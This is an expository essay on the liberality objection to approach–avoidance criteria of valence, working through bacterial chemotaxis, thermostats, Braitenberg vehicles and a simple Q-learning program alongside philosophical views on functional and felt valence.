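# The liberality objection to approach–avoidance criteria of valence

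## The criterion and the charge that it admits too much

Valence is the positive or negative character of a state. Pain and fear have negative valence, while relief and the taste of sugar have positive valence. People can describe how they feel, but researchers have to rely largely on behaviour when studying creatures that cannot. The plainest behavioural sign of valence is that an animal approaches some things and avoids others. Under the approach–avoidance criterion, anything that behaves this way has valence.

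The liberality objection is that this criterion admits far too much. Bacteria swim towards sugars and away from certain poisons. A thermostat brings a room back to a set temperature. A Braitenberg vehicle, an imaginary cart that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described in 1984, has sensors connected directly to its motors and drives towards a lamp or away from it. A reinforcement-learning program a few lines long comes to select actions that yield high numerical rewards. Few people think that any of these enjoys or dislikes anything.

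According to *Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013), the psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the term "valence" into psychology for the forces that attract individuals to desirable objects and repel them from undesirable ones. In that usage, valence belongs to the object, and an object that attracts someone has positive valence almost by definition. Later writers applied the term to emotions and experiences, where inferring valence from approach or avoidance needs an argument.

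### Functional valence, felt valence and moral status

In *Valence*, the philosopher Luca Barlassina gives the everyday sense of the term, in which an experience has valence if it feels pleasant or unpleasant. This is felt valence, and sentience is the capacity for it. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a paper on whether large language models have pleasant or unpleasant states, Williams (2026) defines functional valence as a state that plays the causal role of valence, whether or not anyone consciously experiences it. That role consists of the state's relations to its triggers, to behaviour and to other internal states.

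It is an open question how much of the human role a state must reproduce. Williams calls this a specificity problem, since some effects of pleasure and pain in people may be essential to valence, while others are accidents of human biology. Much of the dispute over liberality depends on the answer. A thermostat may fill the role if it is described coarsely, as "whatever drives the system away from things", but perhaps only mammals fill it if the description is finely detailed.

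Williams reports the widely endorsed view that a being's interests count morally if it is sentient. On that view, functional valence is necessary for sentience but not sufficient, because the states must also be conscious. A machine could therefore have functional valence without its interests counting morally.

The strength of the objection varies across these three targets. It is strongest against a criterion for felt valence, because the criterion then implies that thermostats have feelings, and anyone who also holds that sentience confers moral status would owe them moral consideration. It is much weaker against a criterion for functional valence. Saying that a bacterium has some state that steers it towards sugar comes close to simply describing the bacterium, so the objector has to show that the role of valence involves more than steering.

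Several writers accept evaluation in simple organisms while withholding feeling. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom *Consciousness at sea* quotes, observes that bacteria show patterns of approach and withdrawal, and that there "seems no reason to think that evaluations must always be felt". Tom Cochrane (2019), in *Pain and pleasure*, goes further and offers a mechanism for the difference. Approach and avoidance are necessary for pleasure and pain, he argues, but organisms needed automatic responses to harms and benefits before they could feel either. Pain and pleasure require a higher-level monitor that registers two things at once, the presence of the harm or benefit and the organism's own response to it. Pain represents failure: the organism is trying to get away and the harm is still there. Pleasure represents success in getting hold of a good. Cochrane even proposes an equation:

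intensity of affect = detected strength of the response × detected degree to which the harm or benefit is present

If either factor is zero, the subject feels nothing. A loop that only backs away from heat has no monitor to supply the two readings, so on this theory it avoids heat without feeling pain. Cochrane presents the equation as a hypothesis and hopes for empirical confirmation.

### Three strengths of the criterion

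The criterion comes in a weak, a middling and a demanding form:

- (a) Movement: the system moves towards some things and away from others.
- (b) Internal cause: a state inside the system produces those movements.
- (c) Graded signal: the internal state is signed (it differs for good and bad), comes in degrees, and is temporary.

Hardly anyone says outright that movement alone is enough for valence, though some standard definitions come close. In *The Hierarchical Model of Approach-Avoidance Motivation* (2006), the psychologist Andrew Elliot defines approach motivation as the energising of behaviour by positive stimuli, or its direction towards them, and avoidance motivation as the energising of behaviour by negative stimuli, or its direction away from them. Elliot, Eder and Harmon-Jones (2013), in *Approach–Avoidance Motivation and Emotion*, apply the distinction even to single-celled organisms,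 in which weak light automatically evokes approach and intense light evokes avoidance.

Which systems this definition admits depends on what makes a stimulus positive. Elliot and his co-authors warn that such definitions can become circular without independent indicators of reward and punishment. If a positive stimulus is simply one that the organism approaches, then anything that approaches has positive stimuli, and the definition is equivalent to the movement version. If a positive stimulus is instead one that does the organism good, the Braitenberg vehicle no longer qualifies, because the lamp does it no good, but bacteria still do. Lyon and Kuchling take a position of this second kind in *Valuing what happens* (2021). They tie valence to the ability to discriminate advantage from harm, without which life soon ends, and offer a framework for investigating it in any organism, including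 those without neurons.

*Valent Representation*, by Cochrane, is a clear example of the internal-cause version. It describes a creature with a heat detector. When heat rises, the detector becomes more active and makes the creature move backwards, which reduces the heat reaching it and quiets the detector. Similarly, a hunger detector becomes active when the food level drops and triggers feeding, which shuts the detector down. On Cochrane's account, the detector's activity represents its object positively or negatively because it automatically triggers a response that increases or decreases the object's presence. One inner state thus functions as both a perception and a desire. Cochrane recognizes that negative feedback is common in nature, and the first clause of his definition restricts it to living creatures. Without that clause, his conditions would be very close to version (b).

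*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) comes closest to the graded-signal version. It treats valence as a computation that assigns approach–avoidance weights to inputs and internal states, producing a graded response whose positive values encourage approach and whose negative values promote avoidance. The paper finds this computation in amoebae, fish and mammals. Yet much of its evidence concerns movement, such as amoebae moving towards nutrients and away from irritants. This evidence supports version (a) more directly than it supports a claim about internal processing.

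The terms "signed", "graded" and "occurrent" (present now, as opposed to stored) come from Williams, who calls them thin conditions and does not think they suffice. He illustrates the problem with an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model sentences about taking Tylenol for back pain and raised the dose from safe to dangerous. The model's internal activity shifted along an axis that correlates with human ratings of emotions as positive or negative. This state had a sign and a degree, and it lasted only as long as the processing did. But a judgement that somebody else is in danger, a desire, or a belief about a fictional character's mood could have all three features. If so, version (c) fails to single out valence even among the states of a fairly sophisticated system, and the objection does not depend only on bacteria and thermostats.

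The direction of movement also does not always match the sign of valence. Anger feels bad but often drives people towards its target, and Elliot and his co-authors report that this has led some psychologists to treat motivational direction and emotional valence as separate dimensions. Williams adds that in mammals, different brain networks underlie liking a thing and wanting it. These findings count against inferring the sign of a state from the direction of movement, but they do not refute the sufficiency claim, since an angry animal that charges still has valence of some kind. Some authors would use approach and avoidance only as evidence of valence, not as what valence consists in. Mather (2022), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, looks to what octopuses seek and avoid but denies that automatic, reflex-like choices involve affect.

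### The argument and the ways out of it

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Anything that approaches some things and avoids others has valence.
2. Certain simple systems approach some things and avoid others.
3. Those systems have no valence.
4. Therefore the first premise, which is the criterion, is false.

The argument is valid as long as "valence" keeps the same meaning throughout, and one counterexample would be enough to refute the criterion. A thermostat's lack of feeling refutes a criterion for felt valence but not one for functional valence.

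In a review of Cochrane's book *The Emotional Mind*, the philosopher Colin Klein raises the objection against a theory that already has some protection from it. When blood pressure falls, the body releases the hormone aldosterone, the kidneys retain more sodium, and the pressure rises again. This loop runs inside a living creature and seems to meet Cochrane's conditions, yet Klein finds it a stretch to treat it as a representation at all. He also describes a more elaborate Braitenberg vehicle that circles a light at a distance instead of approaching or fleeing it, using a mechanism no more complex than those Cochrane considers. "Do we proliferate valence?" Klein asks, or do we single out the loops that produce approach and avoidance, apparently arbitrarily, as especially important? He leaves the question open. A defender could answer the aldosterone case by requiring a response of the whole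 organism. The circling vehicle is harder to answer, because it suggests that approach and avoidance may be just two of the many things a simple controller can do.

A defender of the criterion can deny premise 3 and accept that the simple systems have valence. This view has long been tempting. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Jennings, after long study of how amoebae hunt, wrote that if the amoeba were large enough to be part of everyday life, people would at once credit it with pleasure, pain, hunger and desire, "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog". He thought that if it were as big as a whale, crediting it with such states might save a person from being eaten.

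Jennings did not infer that amoebae are conscious. He held that no observation or experiment could settle the matter. Still, his example weakens premise 3 in one respect. If people's certainty that an amoeba lacks valence would disappear once it grew, and size has nothing to do with valence, then that certainty is poor evidence. Their change of mind would also be poor evidence that the amoeba has valence, since a big amoeba might merely fool us. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) compares several stances on which systems are conscious, including a modern counterpart to taking such signs at face value. On this "simple valence" stance, consistent preferences and expressions of liking or dislike count as evidence of consciousness, despite acknowledged reasons to doubt that a system showing them feels anything.

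Another reply is to deny that some of the systems in premise 2 really approach anything. A thermostat stays on its wall, so perhaps it approaches nothing. Jennings found that even swimming protozoa do not head for favourable conditions. They keep going while their movements lead to good conditions and change course when their movements lead away, so they reach good places through a series of avoidances. One might therefore say that they never truly approach. But if only directed movement counts, the nematode worm *C. elegans* fails the test when it searches for food, despite its nervous system, while the Braitenberg cart that steers at a lamp passes. Klein notes that hunger sets the worm on a random search, which is as likely to take it further from a given piece of food as nearer.

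That leaves premise 1, and the most popular response is to require that the system also be alive, conscious, able to learn, or able to weigh one goal against another. Those who add such a condition concede that the original criterion was false and propose a narrower one. The new condition may exclude creatures that do have valence.

### Liberalism and chauvinism

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block called a theory liberal if it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it withholds them from things that have them. He was writing about functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state has the right causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functionalists had accused behaviourism, which considered only inputs and outputs, of liberalism, and they responded by requiring internal states with the right connections.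 Version (b) of the approach–avoidance criterion changes version (a) in the same way, by replacing movement with an internal cause of movement.

Block argued that this solution does not work. His example starts with a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. A machine could be built with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states. Damage to the skin switches on the first state, which plays the tape and switches on the second, which wrinkles the brow. The machine has every causal relation in the theory but, Block says, no pain. A functionalist can answer that the real theory of pain is far richer than this one. Block replied with the example of a robot that runs on a full description of a human being, with a crowd of little men in its head who each carry out one trivial instruction. This case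 is more contentious than the "ouch" machine, because the robot behaves exactly as a person would and intuition is the only reason to deny that it has a mind.

Functionalists objected that physicalism, the view that pain is identical to a particular physical state such as a state of the brain, excludes brainless creatures that have minds. Block made the same kind of objection to functionalism, claiming that any version strict enough to avoid liberalism falls into chauvinism, the error of denying minds to creatures that have them. He was speaking of theories of mind in general, so it does not follow that every restriction on the approach–avoidance criterion must fail in the same way. Each restriction must still avoid both errors. A rule that required the brain networks behind liking in mammals would exclude the bacterium and the thermostat, but it would also exclude the octopus, which, according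 to Mather, guards an injured part of its body and learns which places go with relief from pain.

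## How bacteria, thermostats, Braitenberg vehicles and simple learning programs approach and avoid

Bacteria, thermostats, Braitenberg vehicles and simple learning programs all bring about more of some things and less of others, but by quite different means. Thermostats and learning programs need not move at all. Whether a restriction on the approach–avoidance criterion excludes one of these systems depends on its internal workings.

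### How *Escherichia coli* reaches food without steering

*Escherichia coli*, a human gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre across, swims by rotating thin helical filaments called flagella, each driven by a tiny motor in the cell wall. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curving path, called a run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, jerking about on the spot before it runs again in a new direction. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, gives averages of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 second for a tumble.

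Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured these movements in 1972 with a microscope that automatically followed single cells. In one of their tracks, which Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*, a cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. The length of a run was random, in that the chance of it ending in the next instant did not depend on how long it had already lasted. The new direction after a tumble is also close to random. Antani, Shaji and colleagues (2024) report an average turn of about 70 degrees in *Reassessing the Standard Chemotaxis Framework for Understanding Biased Migration in Helicobacter pylori*, compared with the 90 degrees that completely random turns would average.

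When the cell swims in a gradient of an attractant (a chemical that draws bacteria, such as the amino acid serine), only the timing of the tumbles changes. Runs that carry the cell towards higher concentrations last longer, but each tumble still turns it in a random direction, even after a good run. In Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim*, Berg describes the strategy as picking a direction at random and, if the concentration goes up, postponing the next pick.

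Berg describes a simulation of 100 cells, each followed for ten minutes, in which the average cell drifted up the gradient at only 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8% of its swimming speed. In one simulated track, two long runs accounted for most of the progress. Yet he writes that such a track, seen on a computer screen, gives the impression of a bloodhound following a scent.

A bacterium is too small to steer by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, considered a bacterium two micrometres long. In a gradient that strongly attracts bacteria, the concentrations at its two ends differ by only one part in ten thousand. At a low concentration that bacteria still respond to, a small sample of fluid at either end would hold about 60 molecules, and that number would vary by about 8 through chance alone,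 far more than the difference between the ends. Berg adds that a moving cell always runs into more molecules at its front than at its back, so comparing the two would make every direction look favourable.

The alternative is to compare concentrations over time, and Macnab and Koshland tested which method bacteria use. They put *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, through a device that mixed two streams of fluid in about a fifth of a second, moving the cells from one uniform concentration of serine to another. Afterwards there was no spatial gradient to detect, so only a comparison with the past could affect their swimming. When serine rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly, and for some changes in concentration the effect took up to five minutes to wear off. When serine fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently for about 12 seconds. Cells that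 went through the mixer without a change in concentration swam as usual. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary memory.

Berg recounts a later experiment that illustrates the same point. Brown and Berg used an enzyme to generate an attractant evenly throughout the fluid, so its concentration rose everywhere at once. All the runs grew longer, whichever way the cells were heading. The cells responded as they would when approaching food, although no direction led to more food than any other. Runs lengthen when conditions improve over time, which in nature usually happens because the cell is swimming the right way.

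The response to worsening conditions is less clear. Macnab and Koshland inferred that cells swimming down a gradient tumble more than normal, and the review *Twists and turns* also describes runs in unfavourable directions as shorter. But Berg reports that cells ignore gradual decreases in an attractant and gradual increases in a repellent, which is why he calls *E. coli* an "optimist". The experiments can be reconciled, because Macnab and Koshland removed three quarters of the serine in a fifth of a second, while a swimming cell meets much gentler changes. If Berg is right about those gentler changes, the cell leaves a poison much as it reaches a sugar, by running for longer while conditions improve. Macnab and Koshland thought the established term "avoidance response" was misleading for the tumble, since the new direction is random and may lead straight back.

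This does not hold for all bacteria. Some crawl over surfaces instead of swimming, and *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients to direct chemotaxis on surfaces* describes some that compare concentrations along the length of their bodies. A philosopher who argues that *E. coli* does not approach food, on the grounds that it cannot steer, would need a different argument for these cells.

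### The pathway from receptor to motor

The chemistry that links food to tumbling is among the best understood in biology. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network with reduced number* *of components*, describe it in detail, and it comes down to five steps:

1. Receptors in the cell membrane bind chemicals from outside. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, list five types, which respond to serine, to aspartate (another amino acid), to short protein fragments, to certain sugars and to oxygen. Some of them also detect repellents.
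2. The receptors control CheA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. Attractants lower CheA's activity, and repellents raise it.
3. CheY with its phosphate, written CheY-P, travels to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely. More CheY-P therefore means more tumbling.
4. Another enzyme, CheZ, quickly strips the phosphate off again, so the level of CheY-P follows the current activity of CheA.
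5. Two further enzymes adjust the receptors. CheR attaches methyl groups (small clusters of carbon and hydrogen) to them, which raises CheA's activity, and CheB removes the groups, which lowers it.

When a cell swims into fluid containing more attractant, more attractant binds to its receptors, CheA becomes less active, CheY-P levels fall, and the motors turn counter-clockwise for longer. Over the next few seconds the receptors gain methyl groups, which return CheA to its usual activity, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again unless the attractant concentration has risen further.

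Because methylation lags behind binding, it retains a trace of the recent past. Berg describes how researchers measured the span of this memory. They tethered a cell to glass by the stub of a single flagellum, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and gave it brief pulses of attractant from a fine pipette. Counter-clockwise rotation became more likely for about one second, then less likely than normal for about three, and the two effects cancelled exactly. From this, one can work out the response to any small change. If the weighting is treated as even within each period, the rule is:

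change in the tendency to run ∝ (average concentration over the last second) − (average over the three seconds before)

If the concentration climbs steadily from 10 to 14 units in four seconds, the average over the last second (13.5) exceeds the average over the previous three (11.5) by 2, and the cell tends to keep running. If the concentration then stays at 14, the difference falls to zero within four seconds. Mutants that lack CheR and CheB show no second phase in their response, which links the negative half of the comparison to methylation. The system is so sensitive that one additional bound molecule, in a cell with about 600 aspartate receptors, briefly shifts the proportion of counter-clockwise rotation by about 0.1.

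Engineers have a name for the arrangement. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that an established model of the pathway contains integral feedback, in which a system corrects itself according to the accumulated total of its past errors. A stripped-down version shows how this works. Let *A* be the activity of CheA, *m* the level of methylation and *L* the strength of the signal from bound attractant, with *A* = *m* − *L*. CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *a*, and CheB removes them at a rate *bA*, because it acts only on active receptors. Then:

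rate of change of *m* = *a* − *bA*

Methylation stops changing only when *A* = *a*/*b*. Because this value does not depend on *L*, activity returns to the same baseline at any constant concentration. If *L* instead rises at a steady rate *g*, activity settles at (*a* − *g*)/*b*, below the baseline, and stays there while the rise continues. Changing the amounts of the enzymes shifts the baseline, but activity still returns to it exactly. Yi and colleagues argue that any system with such robust and exact adaptation must contain integral feedback in some form.

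In effect, the pathway measures how fast conditions are improving, not how good they are. In the simplified model, a cell tumbles as often in steady plenty as in steady scarcity, and real cells come close to this for many chemicals. They also respond to relative changes, as *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains, so a rise from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

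This memory is useful but not essential. Kargeti and colleagues deleted the gene for CheR and let the bacteria evolve for 30 rounds of up to 16 hours in soft agar, a gel in which cells that follow nutrients spread furthest. The most successful lines regained about half the normal spread. Evolved cells also drifted up gradients in liquid, apparently by a mechanism that needs no short-term adaptation. Strains without CheA, CheY or the receptors never recovered. A criterion that required a memory of recent conditions would therefore include the ordinary cell but might exclude the evolved one, although both climb gradients.

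An attractant also doesn't have to benefit the cell. Lecuit also reproduces experiments from 1969 in which the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still gathered around it. Normal cells ignored pyruvate, a compound that they readily use for energy. The receptors detect particular molecules, and natural selection has presumably favoured receptors for molecules that usually accompany good living conditions. Anyone who defines a positive stimulus as one that benefits the organism has to say whether galactose is positive for Adler's mutants. It would be positive if judged by what the receptor evolved to do, but valence would then depend on a cell's ancestry as well as its present workings.

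### What a thermostat keeps in range

A heating thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a chosen temperature, the set point, and switches a boiler on or off. The difference between the two is the error signal:

error = set point − measured temperature

If a thermostat switched at exactly 20°C, tiny fluctuations would turn the boiler on and off continually, so designers add a switching band. With a set point of 20°C and a band of half a degree on either side, the boiler comes on when the room cools to 19.5°C and goes off when it warms to 20.5°C. Between those limits the switch stays as it was, so its position depends on which limit the room reached last, which gives the thermostat a sort of one-bit memory. In older models the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the temperature changes and opens or closes an electrical contact.

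The heating's behaviour can look more complex than this mechanism. For example, a house might lose heat with a time constant of five hours (with the boiler off, it would close about 63% of the gap to the outdoor temperature in that time) and have a boiler strong enough to hold it 30 degrees above the outdoor temperature. When it is 5°C outside, the boiler alternates between about 20 minutes on and 20 minutes off. At −5°C, it is on for about an hour and then off for 12 minutes. The thermostat's switch has the same two positions in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the weather and how the house loses heat, though an observer might well describe the thermostat as working harder against the cold.

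A thermostat doesn't move, but that does not settle whether it approaches 20°C or avoids the cold, because changing one's surroundings can serve the same purpose as moving. A person can avoid the cold by lighting a fire as well as by walking to a warmer room.

A better reason for doubt is that "reaching a value and staying there" describes too many things. A marble in a bowl, for example, rolls to the bottom and returns there after a push. Unlike the marble, the thermostat has one part that measures the temperature and another that uses a separate supply of energy to change it. Those parts make it a controller, and calling it one explains everything it does. The word "approach" adds little, except perhaps the false suggestion that 20°C is good for the thermostat. If someone turns the dial to 12°C, the thermostat holds the room at 12°C and is no worse off.

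The thermostat's control is also one-sided. If it governs only a boiler, it cannot cool the room, so when a heatwave brings the room to 30°C, the switch stays open. It keeps the temperature in range only if the weather provides any cooling needed. *E. coli* has a similar bias on Berg's account, since its runs get longer when conditions improve but do not change when conditions gradually worsen.

Methylation in the bacterium also works something like a thermostat, holding the activity of CheA near a set value. The cell can approach food only because this correction lags by a few seconds. If it were instantaneous, every change in CheY-P would vanish before it could affect the motors.

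### Braitenberg's vehicles

The carts in Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* have no set point and no memory. The first has one sensor and one motor, and drives faster the warmer it gets. It moves quickly through warm places and stays longer in cold ones, so an observer might suppose that it dislikes warmth. Biologists would call this kinesis, which Simmchen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) define in *Perspective on Interdisciplinary Approaches on Chemotaxis* as a change in an organism's speed of movement or rotation with the intensity of a stimulus. They define taxis as movement whose direction depends on how the stimulus is distributed.

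Vehicles 2 and 3 show taxis. Each has a left and a right light sensor at the front and a left and a right wheel at the back, and each wheel has its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the same side (uncrossed) or the opposite side (crossed). Light can either excite the motors (speed them up) or inhibit them (slow them down), so there are four possible carts. In the table, *s*L and *s*R are the amounts of light at the left and right sensors, *k* is a positive constant, and *v* is the speed at which the inhibited motors turn in the dark.

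| Cart | Wires | Left wheel speed | Right wheel speed | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Uncrossed, exciting | *k s*L | *k s*R | Fear |
| 2b | Crossed, exciting | *k s*R | *k s*L | Aggression |
| 3a | Uncrossed, inhibiting | *v* − *k s*L | *v* − *k s*R | Love |
| 3b | Crossed, inhibiting | *v* − *k s*R | *v* − *k s*L | Exploration |

A cart turns towards the side of its slower wheel. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor receives 3 units of light and the right sensor 1, and let *k* = 1 and *v* = 5. Cart 2a's wheels then turn at speeds of 3 on the left and 1 on the right, so it turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. Cart 2b's speeds are 1 and 3, so it turns towards the lamp and accelerates as the light grows stronger, until it hits the lamp. Cart 3a's speeds are 2 and 4, so it also turns towards the lamp, but it slows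 down as it approaches and stops in front of it. Cart 3b's speeds are 4 and 2, so it turns away, moving slowly while the light is strong and speeding up as it leaves, until another lamp slows it down.

Turning depends on the right wheel's speed minus the left wheel's. That difference is *k*(*s*L − *s*R) for both aggression and love, so the two carts steer identically. They differ only in forward speed, which rises with the light for aggression and falls for love. Fear and exploration also share a steering rule, with the opposite sign. If the fearful cart points exactly at the lamp, both sensors receive the same light, so both wheels turn at the same speed and the cart drives straight into the lamp. A slight nudge to either side would make it turn away.

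A later version, vehicle 3c, has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, each wired differently. It turns away from heat, charges at light bulbs and spends much of its time where oxygen and organic matter are plentiful. Braitenberg remarks playfully that one can hardly deny it a system of values, but a field report on a small animal could describe behavior in the same way.

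Braitenberg drew a lesson from his vehicles that he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is much easier to build a machine and watch what it does than to work out a mechanism from behaviour, partly because many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. People who try to infer the mechanism also tend to overestimate how complicated it is. Berg's simulated bacterium, for example, looks like a bloodhound but picks its directions at random.

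This makes it hard to base a claim about valence on movement. A cart that reaches a lamp might have the wiring of 2b or of 3a, or it might have a single sensor and a rule for tumbling less when the light increases. If valence depends on the mechanism, watching the cart reach the lamp is not enough to tell whether it has valence. Experiments can help distinguish the mechanisms, though. Macnab and Koshland discovered what kind of comparison their bacteria make by exposing them to a sudden change with no gradient, a situation in which the candidate mechanisms lead to different behaviour. The carts can be tested in the same way. If the lights dim evenly across the whole room, a cart that tumbles less when the light increases will lose its long runs, while a two-sensor cart will still turn according to the difference between left and right.

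### A learning program with two actions

A Braitenberg vehicle's wiring determines what it will approach, whereas a reinforcement-learning program starts with no preferences and acquires them from numbers its programmer calls rewards. Tomasik (2014) describes the basic set-up in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*. In a given state, the program, or agent, selects an action that takes it to another state and may yield a reward. It then adjusts its inclinations to get as much reward as possible in the long run, giving less weight to later rewards.

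One of the best-known methods is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The program stores a number *Q* for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking it. After every action it applies this update:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* + γ max *Q*′ − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and max *Q*′ is the highest stored value among the actions available in the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far each experience shifts the estimate. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the program has just found and what it had stored. *Q* rises when things turn out better than the estimate and falls when they turn out worse.

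In the simplest case the task ends after one action, so there is no next state and the term with γ drops out. Suppose pressing a left button always yields +1, pressing a right button always yields −1, both values start at 0, and α = 0.5. The first press of the left button raises its value to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. After three presses of each button, the figures are as follows.

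| Press | Error, left | *Q*, left | Error, right | *Q*, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second | +0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Third | +0.25 | 0.875 | −0.25 | −0.875 |

The values move towards +1 and −1, with each press halving the remaining distance. A separate rule uses these values to choose actions. A common rule selects the action with the highest value nine times out of ten and picks at random otherwise, so that the program keeps trying alternatives. The program would press the two buttons equally often at the start, but with the values in the last row it presses left 95% of the time. Here, "approaching" the left button and "avoiding" the right one consist only of this change in how often the program presses each button.

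The discount factor matters when a reward lies several steps away. Suppose that the only action in a first room leads, without reward, to a second room, where the only action yields +1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the first visit raises the value of the second room's action to 0.5 and leaves the value of the first room's action at 0. On the second visit, the value of the first room's action rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and on the third to 0.45. If the first room had another exit that led to no reward, the program would come to favour the door to the second room, although opening that door has never itself been rewarded. Neither the thermostat nor the Braitenberg carts described here can learn to favour an action because it leads to a later reward.

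The signs of the rewards alone do not justify reading the +1 as a pleasure and the −1 as a pain, because the program behaves the same way when both rewards are positive. Adding 10 to both rewards makes left yield 11 and right yield 9. After three presses of each, the stored values are 9.625 and 7.875. The gap is still 1.75, so the program still presses left on 95% of occasions and "avoids" right, even though right's reward and stored value are now both positive.

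The sign of a reward can affect what a simple learning program does. Suppose a program always chooses the button with the highest value, both buttons start at 0, and it happens to press right first. If the reward is −1, the value of right falls to −0.5 and the program switches to left. If the reward is 9, the value of right rises to 4.5 and the program keeps pressing right for ever. Similarly, in a task that the program can cut short, it learns to finish quickly if every step brings a negative reward and to linger if every step brings a positive one. In each case, though, a reward functions as good or bad only by comparison with something else, such as the starting values or the option of stopping.

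The program's prediction error and the bacterium's signal both depend on how the present differs from a stored baseline, and both fade when nothing changes. The error halves with each press, and the activity of CheA returns to its set value. Tomasik cites evidence for a much closer parallel in animals, whose dopamine system appears to carry out a form of the same kind of learning as the program. The program's stored values affect its choices until new experience overwrites them, whereas the bacterium's methylation reflects only the last few seconds, though whether single cells can also learn is disputed.

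### Which versions of the criterion each system meets

Version (a) of the criterion requires movement towards some things and away from others. Version (b) also requires an internal state that causes this movement, and version (c) further requires that state to be signed, graded and temporary.

| System | (a) Movement | (b) Internal cause | (c) Graded signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Yes, on average | Yes, the level of CheY-P | Yes, relative to a baseline |
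| Thermostat | Only if changing the room counts | On the same condition | Partly |
| Braitenberg vehicles 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes, the signals in the wires | No, the signals have no sign |
| Q-learning program | Only if choosing counts | On the same condition | Partly |

Of these systems, *E. coli* qualifies most fully. A single run may go in any direction, so the cell moves towards food only on average over many runs, and a critic who insists on directed movement will deny that it meets even version (a). But its behaviour has a clear internal cause in CheY-P, whose level falls when attractants increase and rises when repellents do. This level varies by degrees and returns to normal within seconds of an ordinary change. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, accepts valence in bacteria on roughly these grounds, and holds that the value of a signal is implicit in the processes that coordinate the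 motors. Berg jokes that the corresponding variable in his simulation might be called "happiness", but the variable does have the features that version (c) requires. CheY-P also pools the output of several kinds of receptor, even when the chemicals they detect have opposing effects, but whether this makes it a central evaluation is a further question.

In a mechanical thermostat, the bend of the metal strip is graded, temporary and signed, since the strip lies on one side or the other of its position at the set point. But the strip controls the boiler only through a switch that is either open or closed, so the size of the error has no effect on the boiler. A controller that turned the boiler up in proportion to the error would fully satisfy version (c), provided that warming a room counts as approach. It would be strange if that change gave the thermostat valence.

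The learning program has many signed and graded numbers, but none has all the required features and the right effects. Its *Q*-values guide the choice between actions, but they are stored rather than temporary. The prediction error is temporary but arrives after the action, so it affects only later choices. A defender could point to the program's comparison of the stored values at the moment of choice, which is temporary and produces the action. But that comparison ranks one option above another and need not mark either as bad.

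The carts' failure to meet version (c) is the most surprising result, because their behaviour is the most lifelike of the four. Given the same light, the fearful cart and the aggressive cart have identical signals in their wires. The route of the wires makes a lamp repel one cart and attract the other, and that route never changes, so neither cart has a temporary state that marks the lamp as good or bad. The difference in speed between the wheels does have a sign, but it only distinguishes left from right. A small circuit would fix this by subtracting the light reading of a moment ago from the present one, which would give a positive output as the light grew and a negative output as it faded. If that output controlled how often the cart changed direction, the cart would meet version (c) as well as *E. coli* does.

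## The view that these simple systems do have valence

If *E. coli* has an internal signal that is graded, temporary and different for better and worse conditions, perhaps the bacterium does have valence, and the liberality objection is wrong to treat that result as absurd. People who respond this way mean different things by it. Some biologists and modellers attribute valence to simple organisms but leave open whether those organisms feel anything. Others hold that every living cell feels. A few attribute a small amount of feeling to learning programs, which are not alive.

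### Valence without a claim about feeling

Many psychologists regard valence and arousal as the two halves of core affect, the raw material of emotion. In *Valuing what happens*, Lyon and Kuchling complain that nobody can yet say what valence is or where in nature it occurs, and they blame the narrowness of the research. Scientists still disagree about whether animals with brains have emotions, and they pay almost no attention to animals simpler than bees and fruit flies, let alone to organisms without neurons. Lyon and Kuchling's "biogenic" approach starts with what any organism must do to stay alive. To survive, an organism must be able to tell what benefits it from what harms it, and they look for valence in that ability.

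They draw on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who had concluded two decades earlier that affect is rooted in the way single cells keep their internal conditions within livable limits. But their subtitle describes an approach to valence "and (potentially) affect", which allows that a bacterium might discriminate advantage from harm without feeling anything.

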